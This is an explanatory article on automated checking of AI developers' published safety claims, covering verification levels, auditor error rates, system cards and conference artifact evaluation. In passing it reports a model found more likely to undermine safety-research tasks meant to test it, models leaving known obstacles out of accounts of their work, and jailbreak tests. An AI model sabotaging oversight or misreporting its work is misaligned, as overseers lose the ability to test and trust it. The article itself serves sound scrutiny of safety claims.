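# Automated auditing of research artifacts as a check on AI safety claims

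## What would it mean to check a safety claim automatically?

Automated auditing of research artifacts means using software to check a result in a paper or company report against the code, data, model weights, logs and test programs that produced it. Human reviewers at software-engineering conferences have done similar checks since 2011 (Beyer and Winter, 2025). Language models can now read and run code, so they can take over part of this work, and some researchers want to use them to check what AI companies publish about the safety of their models.

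Automated checking is attractive mainly because there is so much to check. A single safety document from a leading company can run to more than 200 pages. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one repository, and *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) predicts that AI agents will do most of the checking of output on that scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a plan for outside audits of the leading AI companies, recommends automated and reproducible procedures wherever feasible. It also draws a useful distinction between evaluation, which means measuring or analysing a model or the organisation that runs it, and verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, a company that counts how often its model refuses harmful requests is evaluating the model,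 and someone who checks the published count against the company's files is verifying a claim.

Eigner and colleagues divide any automatic check into three parts: the claim an author makes, the artifact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool returns. A good tool makes the verdict on the artifact reliable, but it doesn't ensure that the artifact matches the claim. In one of their examples, the proof checker Lean correctly accepted a formal estimate with m+5 derivatives, but the mathematician's text had m+4, so the verdict applied to a different statement.

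### The basic terms

A safety claim is a statement, offered with evidence, that a model lacks some dangerous ability or tendency, or that a safeguard works. Such claims can be narrow or broad. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards), compared with 59% for an earlier model. In a separate overview, OpenAI made the much broader claim that the model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls a bare test score descriptive. The claim becomes normative, in the paper's terms, once the people making it use it to argue that a model is fit to deploy, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

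The computing society ACM defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for a study or that the experiment generated. One example is the fixed index of about 100,000 web documents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to make an evaluation reproducible.

An evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, runs it and scores the output. For Anthropic's long-conversation harness, the company's policy experts specify a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics. An older Claude model plays that user, the model under test replies, and the harness grades the whole conversation against a rubric for the risk being tested.

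Developers report the results in cards. A model card describes one model. On Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, it is the page visitors read before downloading the weights. A system card covers a deployed system and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, is typical. It reports a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% on single harmful requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. In it, Anthropic also judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour to be "low", up from "very low" previously. Both are safety claims, but software can check the percentage much more thoroughly than the judgement.

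### Three kinds of automated check

A deterministic check is a fixed program that gives the same verdict on the same files every time. It can confirm that a file is present or that a number in a table equals a number in a log. It takes few resources to run and its verdicts are hard to dispute, but it finds only the faults its programmer thought of.

Re-execution means running the experiment again and comparing the new result with the published one. This takes computing power, access to the model and a software environment in which the old code still works.

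The third possibility is a model auditor, a language model or agent that reads the artifacts, sometimes runs them, and reports faults. It can take on questions that no fixed program can, such as whether the code computes the quantity that the paper describes. It can also be wrong, and it can give different answers to the same question. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an auditor for research on the internal workings of neural networks. They ran every assessment three times and accepted a pass only when all three runs agreed. Their auditor matched human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. When it could not run code, or could see only the written report, agreement with the experts dropped to about 45% on average, and it gave failing marks to far too much of the work. An auditor therefore works better when it can both read the artifacts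 and run them. Adding more auditors is a weaker remedy because, as Eigner and colleagues point out, two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other.

### Five levels of check

These methods can establish quite different things about a published number. It helps to sort them into five levels:

1. The artifact exists and is complete.
2. The reported numbers trace to logs and code.
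3. Rerunning the experiment gives the same result.
4. The harness scores correctly.
5. The measured result supports the safety claim.

In an invented example, a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests on HR-1000, a test with 1,000 harmful prompts. A second language model, the grader, reads each reply and marks whether it is a refusal. The harness has counted 980 refusals.

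At level 1, a short script is enough. Vishwarupe and colleagues list what an outsider needs for almost exactly this kind of claim: the prompt set, the judge protocol, a model version identifier and the scoring rubric. The script looks for each of these, along with the transcripts and the scoring code, and counts the entries. It fails the release if the judge's instructions are missing, or if there are 940 transcripts for 1,000 prompts. A pass doesn't show that the files are connected to the 98% result, since they could come from another model or another month.

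At level 2, the checker recounts the refusals in the logs, divides by the number of prompts and checks whether the result is 98%. It also compares the model version in the logs with the one in the report, and a model auditor can read the scoring code for any undisclosed change to the denominator. Suppose the code drops 50 prompts on which the model timed out, and the logs hold 931 refusals among the remaining 950. The rate is still 98%, but on a smaller test than the developer reported. Labelling errors are fairly common even in careful documents. Two days after its publication in June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 carried a list of corrections. Several figures had been labelled with the wrong model configuration, and the text had given "max effort" as the best setting on one test when it was "high effort". A pass at level 2 does not rule out that someone edited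 the logs, or ran the test ten times and kept the best run.

For level 3, the checker needs access to the model itself, as weights or through a paid interface, and a tolerance fixed in advance, because a language model's answers vary between runs. If each of 1,000 replies independently had a 2% chance of failure, the number of refusals would have a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.98 × 0.02), or about 4.4, and two runs of the same test would seldom differ by more than 12. If the first run produced 980 refusals, a second run with 972 would be unremarkable, but one with 940 would be a failed reproduction.

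A rerun that gives a different score need not mean that anybody misreported. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% when Anthropic tested it through the programming interface and 99.53% on the company's consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) tells it how to handle such requests. A checker who left out that prompt would miss the published figure for the site by almost five points. Sometimes the rerun doesn't reach the right model. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, an older model answered about 8% of the tasks in its place, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The tests also change. Anthropic warns that scores for its earlier models differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates its evaluations.

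Rerunning the developer's own files is reproduction in the strict sense. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) uses "reproduced" when an independent group obtains the same result with the author's artifacts, and "replicated" when the group uses artifacts developed completely independently. ACM swapped the two words in 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so their meanings are reversed in older computing papers and conference badges. To reproduce the 98%, a second team runs HR-1000 as released. To replicate it, the team writes its own harmful prompts and its own grader and sees whether the model still refuses about as often. Replication is the harder test, but a failure is harder to interpret, since the model may be fine and the new prompts simply nastier. Replication can also expose a bug in the released harness, which reproduction would miss because everyone who runs the harness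 would get the same wrong number.

Level 4 checks for that bug. The checker gives the grader replies that people have already labelled correctly and counts the errors. It can also run what Eigner and colleagues call a perturbation test, which changes one item at a time and repeats the check. If the checker replaces one refusal with a reply that plainly helps with the harmful request, the score should fall by a tenth of a percentage point. If it stays at 98%, the harness is not using that reply. A crude grader might also count every reply that opens with an apology as a refusal. It could then miss replies like those Anthropic found from Fable 5.1, which declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such replies, but a search for "I can't" would have passed them. If people reread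 100 of the 980 supposed refusals on HR-1000 and find that five contain the harmful content, the true refusal rate is closer to 93%.

Some scoring questions have no single right answer. The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, one that included the older model's replies and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A checker can confirm that a harness follows its stated rule, but whether that rule is sensible depends partly on what the reader wants to know. A pass at level 4 also doesn't show that the 1,000 prompts were well chosen.

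That choice comes up at level 5, where the checker has to start from the wording of the claim. "Refuses 98% of the prompts in HR-1000" can be checked as worded, but "refuses harmful requests" first needs a good deal of interpretation. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly, from a construct, which is abstract and can't be. Refusals on a fixed list are a criterion, and safety is a construct. A model auditor could list what the test covers and compare it with what the developer asserts. It would fail the broader claim if all the prompts were single messages in English, or if the developer had trained the model on them. Even a pass would rest on judgement about cases nobody tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now carries a note, added six days after publication,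 that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of Anthropic's November card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that when data are turned into risk ratings, the marginal ratings are "a function of vibes", though he grants that most of the resulting decisions are good.

### How often an auditor is wrong

A deterministic check tests whether two numbers match, but a model auditor can make mistakes, and three of its error rates matter. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 evaluations, 100 of which contain a real fault.

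| | Auditor flags it | Auditor passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the auditor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real fault, 80 of 170, or 47%. So although this auditor catches most faults and flags few sound items, more than half of its flags are wrong.

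Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If only 20 of the 1,000 evaluations are faulty, the same auditor flags 16 of them along with 98 sound ones, and its precision falls to 14%. Someone has to read all 114 reports to find the 16. A recall figure therefore means little without the false-positive rate, and precision measured on a collection with many planted errors will overstate the auditor's precision on ordinary work.

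All three rates also depend on knowing which items are faulty, which is seldom certain in research. The auditor built by Bai and colleagues found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified in 30 research projects, a recall of 77%. It also reported 51 issues that the experts had not. If all 51 were false alarms, its precision would be 57%. Bai and colleagues treat them as real faults that the humans missed. Expert raters scored the auditor's reports above 4.7 out of 5, but these raters were three of the paper's own authors. If the 51 issues are real, the projects contained at least 138 faults, and the human experts, who spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, caught at most 63% of them.

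## How much of what AI companies say about safety can outsiders check?

To check a company's claims about an AI model, most outsiders have only the card published with the model and whatever access to the model they can buy. Researchers who went through such cards claim by claim in 2026 found that outsiders could properly check only a minority of the claims, and that safety claims were harder to check than others.

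### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It was meant to be a one- or two-page record of what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. The idea spread well beyond research. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form derived from the model card, with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments ask companies selling them AI systems. More than 600 public bodies now belong to the coalition behind that form.

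The leading AI developers haven't always published their model cards on time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, but it later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that a spokesperson said on 2 April 2025 that the document was "forthcoming", and that Google still hadn't published it a week later. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the company now puts the full results of its evaluations in separate safety reports and summarises them in the model cards, so a checker who opens only the card will miss most of the evidence.

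Anthropic and OpenAI put much more into the card itself. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is a good example of the current form. It starts with a change log and a safety overview, then describes the training data and OpenAI's internal use of the models. OpenAI next judges whether the models cross its thresholds for dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (roughly, the ability to speed up AI research), and lists the evaluations behind each judgement. Other chapters cover threat models, safeguards, and the models' behaviour and alignment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says much of this material has to be in the card "in case something goes wrong" but looks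 exactly as one would expect.

### Five claims and the evidence behind them

The evidence for individual claims varies widely, even within one company's documents. The table below lists five claims that OpenAI made about its models in autumn 2026, starting with those that have the most published support. They come from the card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September; the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol; and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. One claim has support from outside the company. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026) describes biological safety tests that it ran before the model's release.

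| Claim | Published support | What a rerun would need |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra has OpenAI's strongest safeguards yet | OpenAI's own tests; for biology, also a technical report by SecureBio | The test requests, and versions of the model with some safeguards off |
| GPT-6 Astra resists known jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol | Refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals; an account of how OpenAI made the prompts | The prompts, the grader, and the model without production safeguards |
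| GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Two percentages and a description of a test that OpenAI built | The test environment, and the older model without production safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol | The comparison, the method, and the sample size of more than 54,000 tasks | OpenAI's internal coding tasks and the monitor that raised the flags |
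| GPT-6.2 Sol falls below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement | A list of evaluations and OpenAI's conclusion | The tests, and a rule for turning their results into a verdict |

OpenAI documents the jailbreak claim fairly well. It explains that attacker models wrote the prompts and that half came from an attacker kept out of training, which guards against a model that has only learned to recognise familiar attacks. But the public can't easily repeat the test. Anyone with an account can try jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, but the public product includes classifiers that OpenAI runs around the model, while the figure in the card covers the model alone. A high refusal rate in the public product could therefore come from good classifiers even if the model itself is easy to jailbreak.

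SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, including a version with the biological classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a tester with ordinary access would not have seen the problem. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release.

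Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Outsiders who test Fable can therefore check rather little of what Anthropic says about Mythos.

Researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how common obstacles to outside checking are. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they report that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods. Others require a very large amount of computing power, or a configuration that Anthropic doesn't offer through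 its public interface. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, though Anthropic disclosed more in some respects.

Some safety claims are more credible than others, even when outsiders can't rerun the tests behind them. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, and that jailbreak resistance had got worse before it adjusted the models. A company has little reason to invent results like these. The 0% figure is more doubtful because OpenAI designed the test, ran it and used the result to advertise the product.

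### Two studies of claims

Five claims chosen by hand can't show how common each kind of support is. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury more systematically examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, asking whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field rubric and found 21% of them, or about 13, directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the context of the evaluation. Lack of access would also be an obstacle to checking OpenAI's comparison on its internal coding tasks, however clearly the company described it.

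Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs a common set of tests on many developers' models. On a three-point scale aligned with the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

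The 38.1% and 26.3% figures are for different types of claim. Mahule's abstract gives no cause for the gap, but a likely one is that capability scores often come from public benchmarks, which anyone can download and run, while there is often no standard test for whether a model behaves safely.

The gap between Mahule's 38.1% and Chaudhury's 21% has more to do with the standard each applied. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could verify the claim, and Mahule asked how well the evidence supported it. SecureBio's report gives good evidence for its findings about GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off, but a reader can't verify them directly without that version of the model. The samples also differ. Mahule's includes HELM's reports, which should raise the figure because HELM exists to publish comparable test results and has no product to sell.

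Chance may explain some of the remaining difference. If Chaudhury's 61 claims were a random sample from a much larger pool, 13 successes would be consistent with a true share of about 13% to 33%. Mahule's interval for the overall figure is narrower, from 33.5% to 42.8%. So the two overall figures probably differ, but Chaudhury's 21% is consistent with Mahule's 26.3% for safety claims.

Neither sample represents the frontier companies well. Chaudhury's comes closer, because the study set out to audit what frontier labs publish. But it averages only four claims per document, and a system card can contain hundreds, so a different choice of claims could have changed the result considerably. Mahule's sample leans towards models that anyone can download from Hugging Face, which don't include the most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Downloadable models are easier to check because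 an outsider can rerun a test on the right weights, but many Hugging Face cards come from small teams that publish far less about their tests than OpenAI does, so it's hard to say whether 26.3% is too high or too low for a frontier system card. Together, the two studies make it likely that most published safety claims fall short of what an outside checker needs, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

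### Transparency scores and reporting standards

Other researchers have graded whole companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) contacted 23 developers and scored 13. Seven companies prepared their own transparency reports, and its researchers wrote the other six. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and the other twelve averaged about 36.

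These scores measure disclosure. A company earns points for publishing information, whether or not an outsider has confirmed it. The scores also depend partly on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Companies could respond after the initial scoring, and nearly all the score changes at that stage followed from what they sent in.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, similarly used public information to score 16 companies on eight promises made to the American government in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may well guard their weights carefully without disclosing it, but outsiders can't tell from public documents. Wang and colleagues therefore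 want companies to disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

Reporting standards go into more detail, down to individual tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist while they write, and outsiders can use it to grade the finished report. In an early trial of such grading, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard.

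A technical checklist can still leave out things that affect a result. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues for also reporting the context of an evaluation, and points to the long-standing practice of disclosing conflicts of interest in academic research. For the claims in the table above, a reader should weigh a result differently depending on whether OpenAI or SecureBio produced it, and would also want to know who paid for the test and who could veto publication.

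### What a program can check on a card

Software could check compliance with much of a reporting standard. If developers published their results in a fixed format, a short program could confirm that every result came with certain basic facts. With today's cards, a language model would first have to find those facts in hundreds of pages of prose, and it would sometimes miss them or take them from the wrong place.

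| Field | What a program can confirm | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Each result names a version and says which safeguards were on | The test ran on a different configuration |
| Number of prompts and runs | The numbers are there and fit the percentages | The developer left out unfavourable runs |
| Grader and rubric | The instructions are there | The grader misreads replies |
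| Uncertainty | Each score has an interval that contains it | The prompts don't resemble real use |
| Who ran and paid for the test | Names are there | The developer chose which results to publish |
| Training data | The section has text in it | The text omits an important source |

Simple arithmetic can go a little beyond checking whether a detail was reported. A refusal rate of 91.5% is impossible on a single run of 50 prompts, since 45 refusals make 90% and 46 make 92%. The number of trials matters particularly for a perfect score. Zero failures in 100 independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. A program that flagged every 0% failure rate without a number of trials beside it would be easy to build and useful.

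A program could detect many cases of incomplete protocols and missing access, two of Chaudhury's main reasons for failure, by looking for empty fields and absent files. Ambiguous wording, another main reason, is harder to detect because a fixed program can't determine that "significantly safer" needs a definition. A model auditor probably could.

Some sections of a model card can be filled in and still contain nothing an outsider can check. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI writes that the model trained on "diverse datasets" that went through its data processing pipeline. In the card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind writes that the model has "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". Both sections would pass a completeness check, but it's hard to imagine evidence that would prove either statement false.

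More specific statements about training data are also hard to verify. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so an outsider who questions the model may find no trace of data it was trained on. The outsider has to check both whether the developer used the data it disclosed and whether it disclosed all the data it used. Shen and colleagues consider the second check very difficult, because the outsider has to guess which undisclosed texts to look for. Other facts, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, leave no trace in the model.

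A complete card can also contain mistakes. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Both versions of the card included the scores, so a completeness check would have missed the error. Someone had to look at the configuration or rerun the test to find it.

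A company can disclose a bad result and still play it down. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. The model had also become worse at handling self-harm risks. The Simula researchers complain that Anthropic reported these regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and regard this as the clearest sign that the company presented the model more favourably than the evidence warranted. A checklist would pass the card because Anthropic disclosed the results, but a model auditor that compared each summary with the results below it might catch the mismatch.

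Existing attempts to automate the reading of compliance documents don't settle how well automated auditing of safety claims would work. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models judge technical documentation against the EU's AI Act, using 120 excerpts about fictional but plausible AI systems. Because the systems don't exist, the benchmark can show whether a model assesses the paperwork well, but not whether it would notice that the paperwork was untrue. Human reviewers often don't check accuracy either. The government coalition that Kuehnert and colleagues studied mostly reviews vendors' forms for completeness and leaves each agency to work out whether the answers are accurate.

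### Why developers withhold detail

Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who fill in or read these forms and analysed 39 completed ones. Vendors held back information because they feared legal trouble and helping competitors. They were also unsure how readers would interpret their answers, and saw little reward for giving more detail. Many treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The interviewed vendors had at most 200 employees, so their reasons may not fully apply to a company like OpenAI. For AI companies more generally, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don’t Trust the Process*, list trade secrets, privacy and security as the usual justifications for limiting access. They add that limited access makes it easier for a company to misrepresent how well its system performs.

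Companies have reasonable justifications for withholding some artifacts. OpenAI bases several of its safety tests on challenging conversations with real users, and publishing the originals could expose those people. A public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. It could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well on the test without being safer in general. Publishing detailed questions about biological weapons carries the same risks. Many developers already address these problems by sharing some unpublished material with selected outsiders, such as national AI safety institutes. Technical methods can also verify a result without releasing the material behind it.

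Privacy, security and trade secrets don't explain every gap in what developers disclose. A developer can report the number of prompts in a test, the model version, which safeguards were on and the grader's error rate without revealing the prompts. When a model card omits these facts, it's probably because nobody required them.

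## What do artifact evaluation and reproducibility tracking already verify?

Conferences in several branches of computer science invite authors to submit the code and data behind their papers for volunteers to test. This process, called artifact evaluation, is good at confirming that artifacts exist and run, but less often confirms that a result can be reproduced. Machine learning conferences mostly rely on a checklist that authors fill in themselves. Neither covers company safety reports, but both have run into problems that a scheme for checking those reports would face.

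### How artifact evaluation works

The first formal trial of artifact evaluation took place in 2011 at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference. Krishnamurthi, who helped run the trial, reports in *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences* that the organisers invited artifacts for all 34 accepted papers and received 14. One team that didn't submit couldn't get legal permission in time, and another had a disk crash. A committee of 12 tested the 14 artifacts and found that 7 met expectations. Some of the failures had trivial causes, such as a student sending the wrong version. Krishnamurthi argued that leaving artifacts unexamined allows sloppiness and occasionally dishonesty.

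The procedure is more elaborate now. D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues chaired it between 2021 and 2025 at EuroSys, a large computer systems conference, and describe it in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (2025). Participation is voluntary and open only to accepted papers. Authors have about two weeks after acceptance to submit the artifact and an appendix listing the paper's main claims, the experiments that support them, and the hardware those experiments need.

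Reviewers, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, spend the first week or so checking that they can install the software and that nothing is missing. Then they run the experiments. Each reviewer votes yes or no on every badge the authors have requested. The authors see the reviews as they arrive and can repair the artifact before the deadline. In 2025 the evaluation took about 20 days from submission to decision, down from 47 in 2022. The badges appear on the paper's first page. A paper whose artifact fails still appears in the proceedings, without the badge.

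### What each badge certifies

ACM defines five badges, and *FSE 2021 Artifact Evaluation Track* (Abrahão, Mendez and Louridas, 2021) gives the definitions reviewers use. The last column of this table places each badge on the five-level scale introduced earlier.

| Badge | What it certifies | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifacts are in a permanent public archive | Part of level 1, since they may be incomplete |
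| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifacts are documented, relevant to the main results, as complete as possible, and they run | Level 1 and part of level 2 |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The same, with documentation and structure good enough for others to build on | The same as Functional |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts | Level 3, for the main results |
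| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' artifacts | Level 3 with new artifacts, and indirect evidence on level 4 |

Suppose the developer of the invented refusal test HR-1000 had published its 98% result as a conference paper. The paper could earn the Available badge if the developer archived the prompts and code. For the Functional badge, reviewers would also have to run the scripts that produced the results, but the definition doesn't require them to trace the 98% back to the logs. For Results Reproduced, they would rerun the test and get roughly 98% again. That rerun wouldn't expose a bug in the grader, but the work for Results Replicated might. None of the badges covers level 5, whether a high score on HR-1000 means the model is safe.

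Some conferences award only the badge that is easiest to earn. OSDI, another leading systems conference, evaluated only availability in 2026, and USENIX, which organises it, stated that the badge does not require artifacts to be functional, correct or documented. Readers therefore need to check which badge a paper has.

Under ACM's definitions, an artifact can earn the Functional or Reusable badge without becoming public, as long as the reviewers can see it. This would suit a company that won't publish its jailbreak prompts. ACM also lets authors leave out proprietary components and supply substitutes for proprietary data. If a company used that exception for its model and its prompts, reviewers could award a badge to a test harness without seeing the test the company ran.

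### Five years at EuroSys

D'Elia and colleagues give the number of badges for each year:

| Year | Papers accepted | Artifacts submitted | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 38 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 33 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| 2023 | 54 | 32 | 31 | 24 | 8 |
| 2024 | 71 | 33 | 32 | 25 | 12 |
| 2025 | 85 | 45 | 44 | 42 | 21 |
| Total | 293 | 165 | 161 | 136 | 75 |

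Reviewers confirmed the main results of about a quarter of the accepted papers. The yearly success rates imply that authors applied for the Reproduced badge about 110 times and got it about two thirds of the time. That leaves about 180 papers, most of those without the badge, whose results nobody tried to reproduce. Results for 2026 look better. Sysartifacts, a site that records evaluations at systems conferences, lists 29 artifacts that earned all three badges and 25 that earned the first two.

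Artifact evaluation takes a lot of people. The 2025 committee had 98 members for 45 artifacts, because each artifact gets about three reviews and each reviewer handles only one to three artifacts. Few reviewers return the next year, so most are new. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) calls this approach unsustainable as submissions grow and proposes using AI agents to help.

Special hardware causes much of the difficulty in evaluating artifacts. Some experiments run only on the authors' own machines, so reviewers have to log in remotely and trust that the machine is doing what the authors say. Some institutions forbid such access. Machine learning papers are particularly hard to evaluate because they often need expensive graphics processors. cTuning warns in its reviewers' guide that retraining a deep learning model can take weeks or months, so not every artifact can receive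 the Reproduced badge. Long experiments, scarce hardware and badly packaged artifacts also caused the slump at EuroSys in 2023.

The standards are vague as well. ACM says artifacts must be "complete", but many conferences, including EuroSys, accept a minimal working example. ACM also doesn't specify whether a good guide to running the scripts makes up for undocumented source code. EuroSys responded by turning the definitions into checklists of concrete criteria, which reviewers surveyed in 2022 found made their job easier.

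A checklist is less help in deciding whether a result supports a claim. Two runs of the same program on the same machine can differ slightly, so somebody has to decide how close is close enough. sysartifacts' *Available Badges* calls for results "within the allowed tolerance" that are consistent with the paper's main claims. Somebody also has to decide which claims are the main ones. At EuroSys the authors do this in their appendix, and artifact reviewers usually test only some of the paper's experiments. Several times, these reviewers asked why the authors had left out parts of the paper that seemed important, and the chairs found it hard to judge who was right because they didn't know the work in detail. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that the paper's own reviewers should list the results they expect the artifact to support. That seems sensible, since authors have a reason to choose the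 claims that reproduce most easily.

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found badges on 63 of the papers it examined (9.8%), but some of these still showed signs of poor reproducibility. The paper suggests that some early badges mainly rewarded the presence of artifacts.

### Checklists and challenges in machine learning

MLSys, a conference on systems for machine learning, uses the ACM badges, so D'Elia and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that machine learning conferences have no artifact evaluation. But the largest conferences do work differently. NeurIPS, for example, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and authors attach their answers to the paper. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* that reviewers rarely test those answers against the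 code.

NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors should be rewarded for being open about limitations. This is a good way to encourage honest answers, but it also means that an accepted paper may not meet every item on the checklist.

The same guidelines contain some firmer checks. Anyone who submits a new dataset must include a machine-readable description of it, and a program then checks whether the links work and the required fields are present. NeurIPS rejected submissions without review if they clearly lacked a valid description. If a paper's main contribution is software, such as an evaluation toolkit, the authors must release the code, and reviewers must verify that they can access and run it. This rule could cover a new safety test with its own software,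 but NeurIPS would not check the scores that companies later reported on that test.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is a separate venue for reruns of published work. It began at the ICLR conference in 2018 and is an official NeurIPS track for the first time this year. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study must first pass peer review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it may confirm the original result, confirm part of it or fail to reproduce it. The challenge recommends that these studies share their own code but doesn't require it.

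The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) accepted 16 papers. Two teams independently examined the same paper on interpretable neural networks, and two others examined the same method for making recommendations fairer. Such studies can go much deeper than a badge review and can test whether a finding extends to new settings, but there are very few of them. The five leading AI conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, so an author there can safely assume that nobody will write a reproduction study of their paper.

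### How reproducible is AI research?

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, looked at all 56,800 papers that those five conferences published between 2014 and 2024. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text of each paper and record which of seven items it provided, including code, public data and a description of the hardware. The model also had to quote the passage supporting each answer. On 160 papers labelled by hand, its F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, was above 90% for most items.

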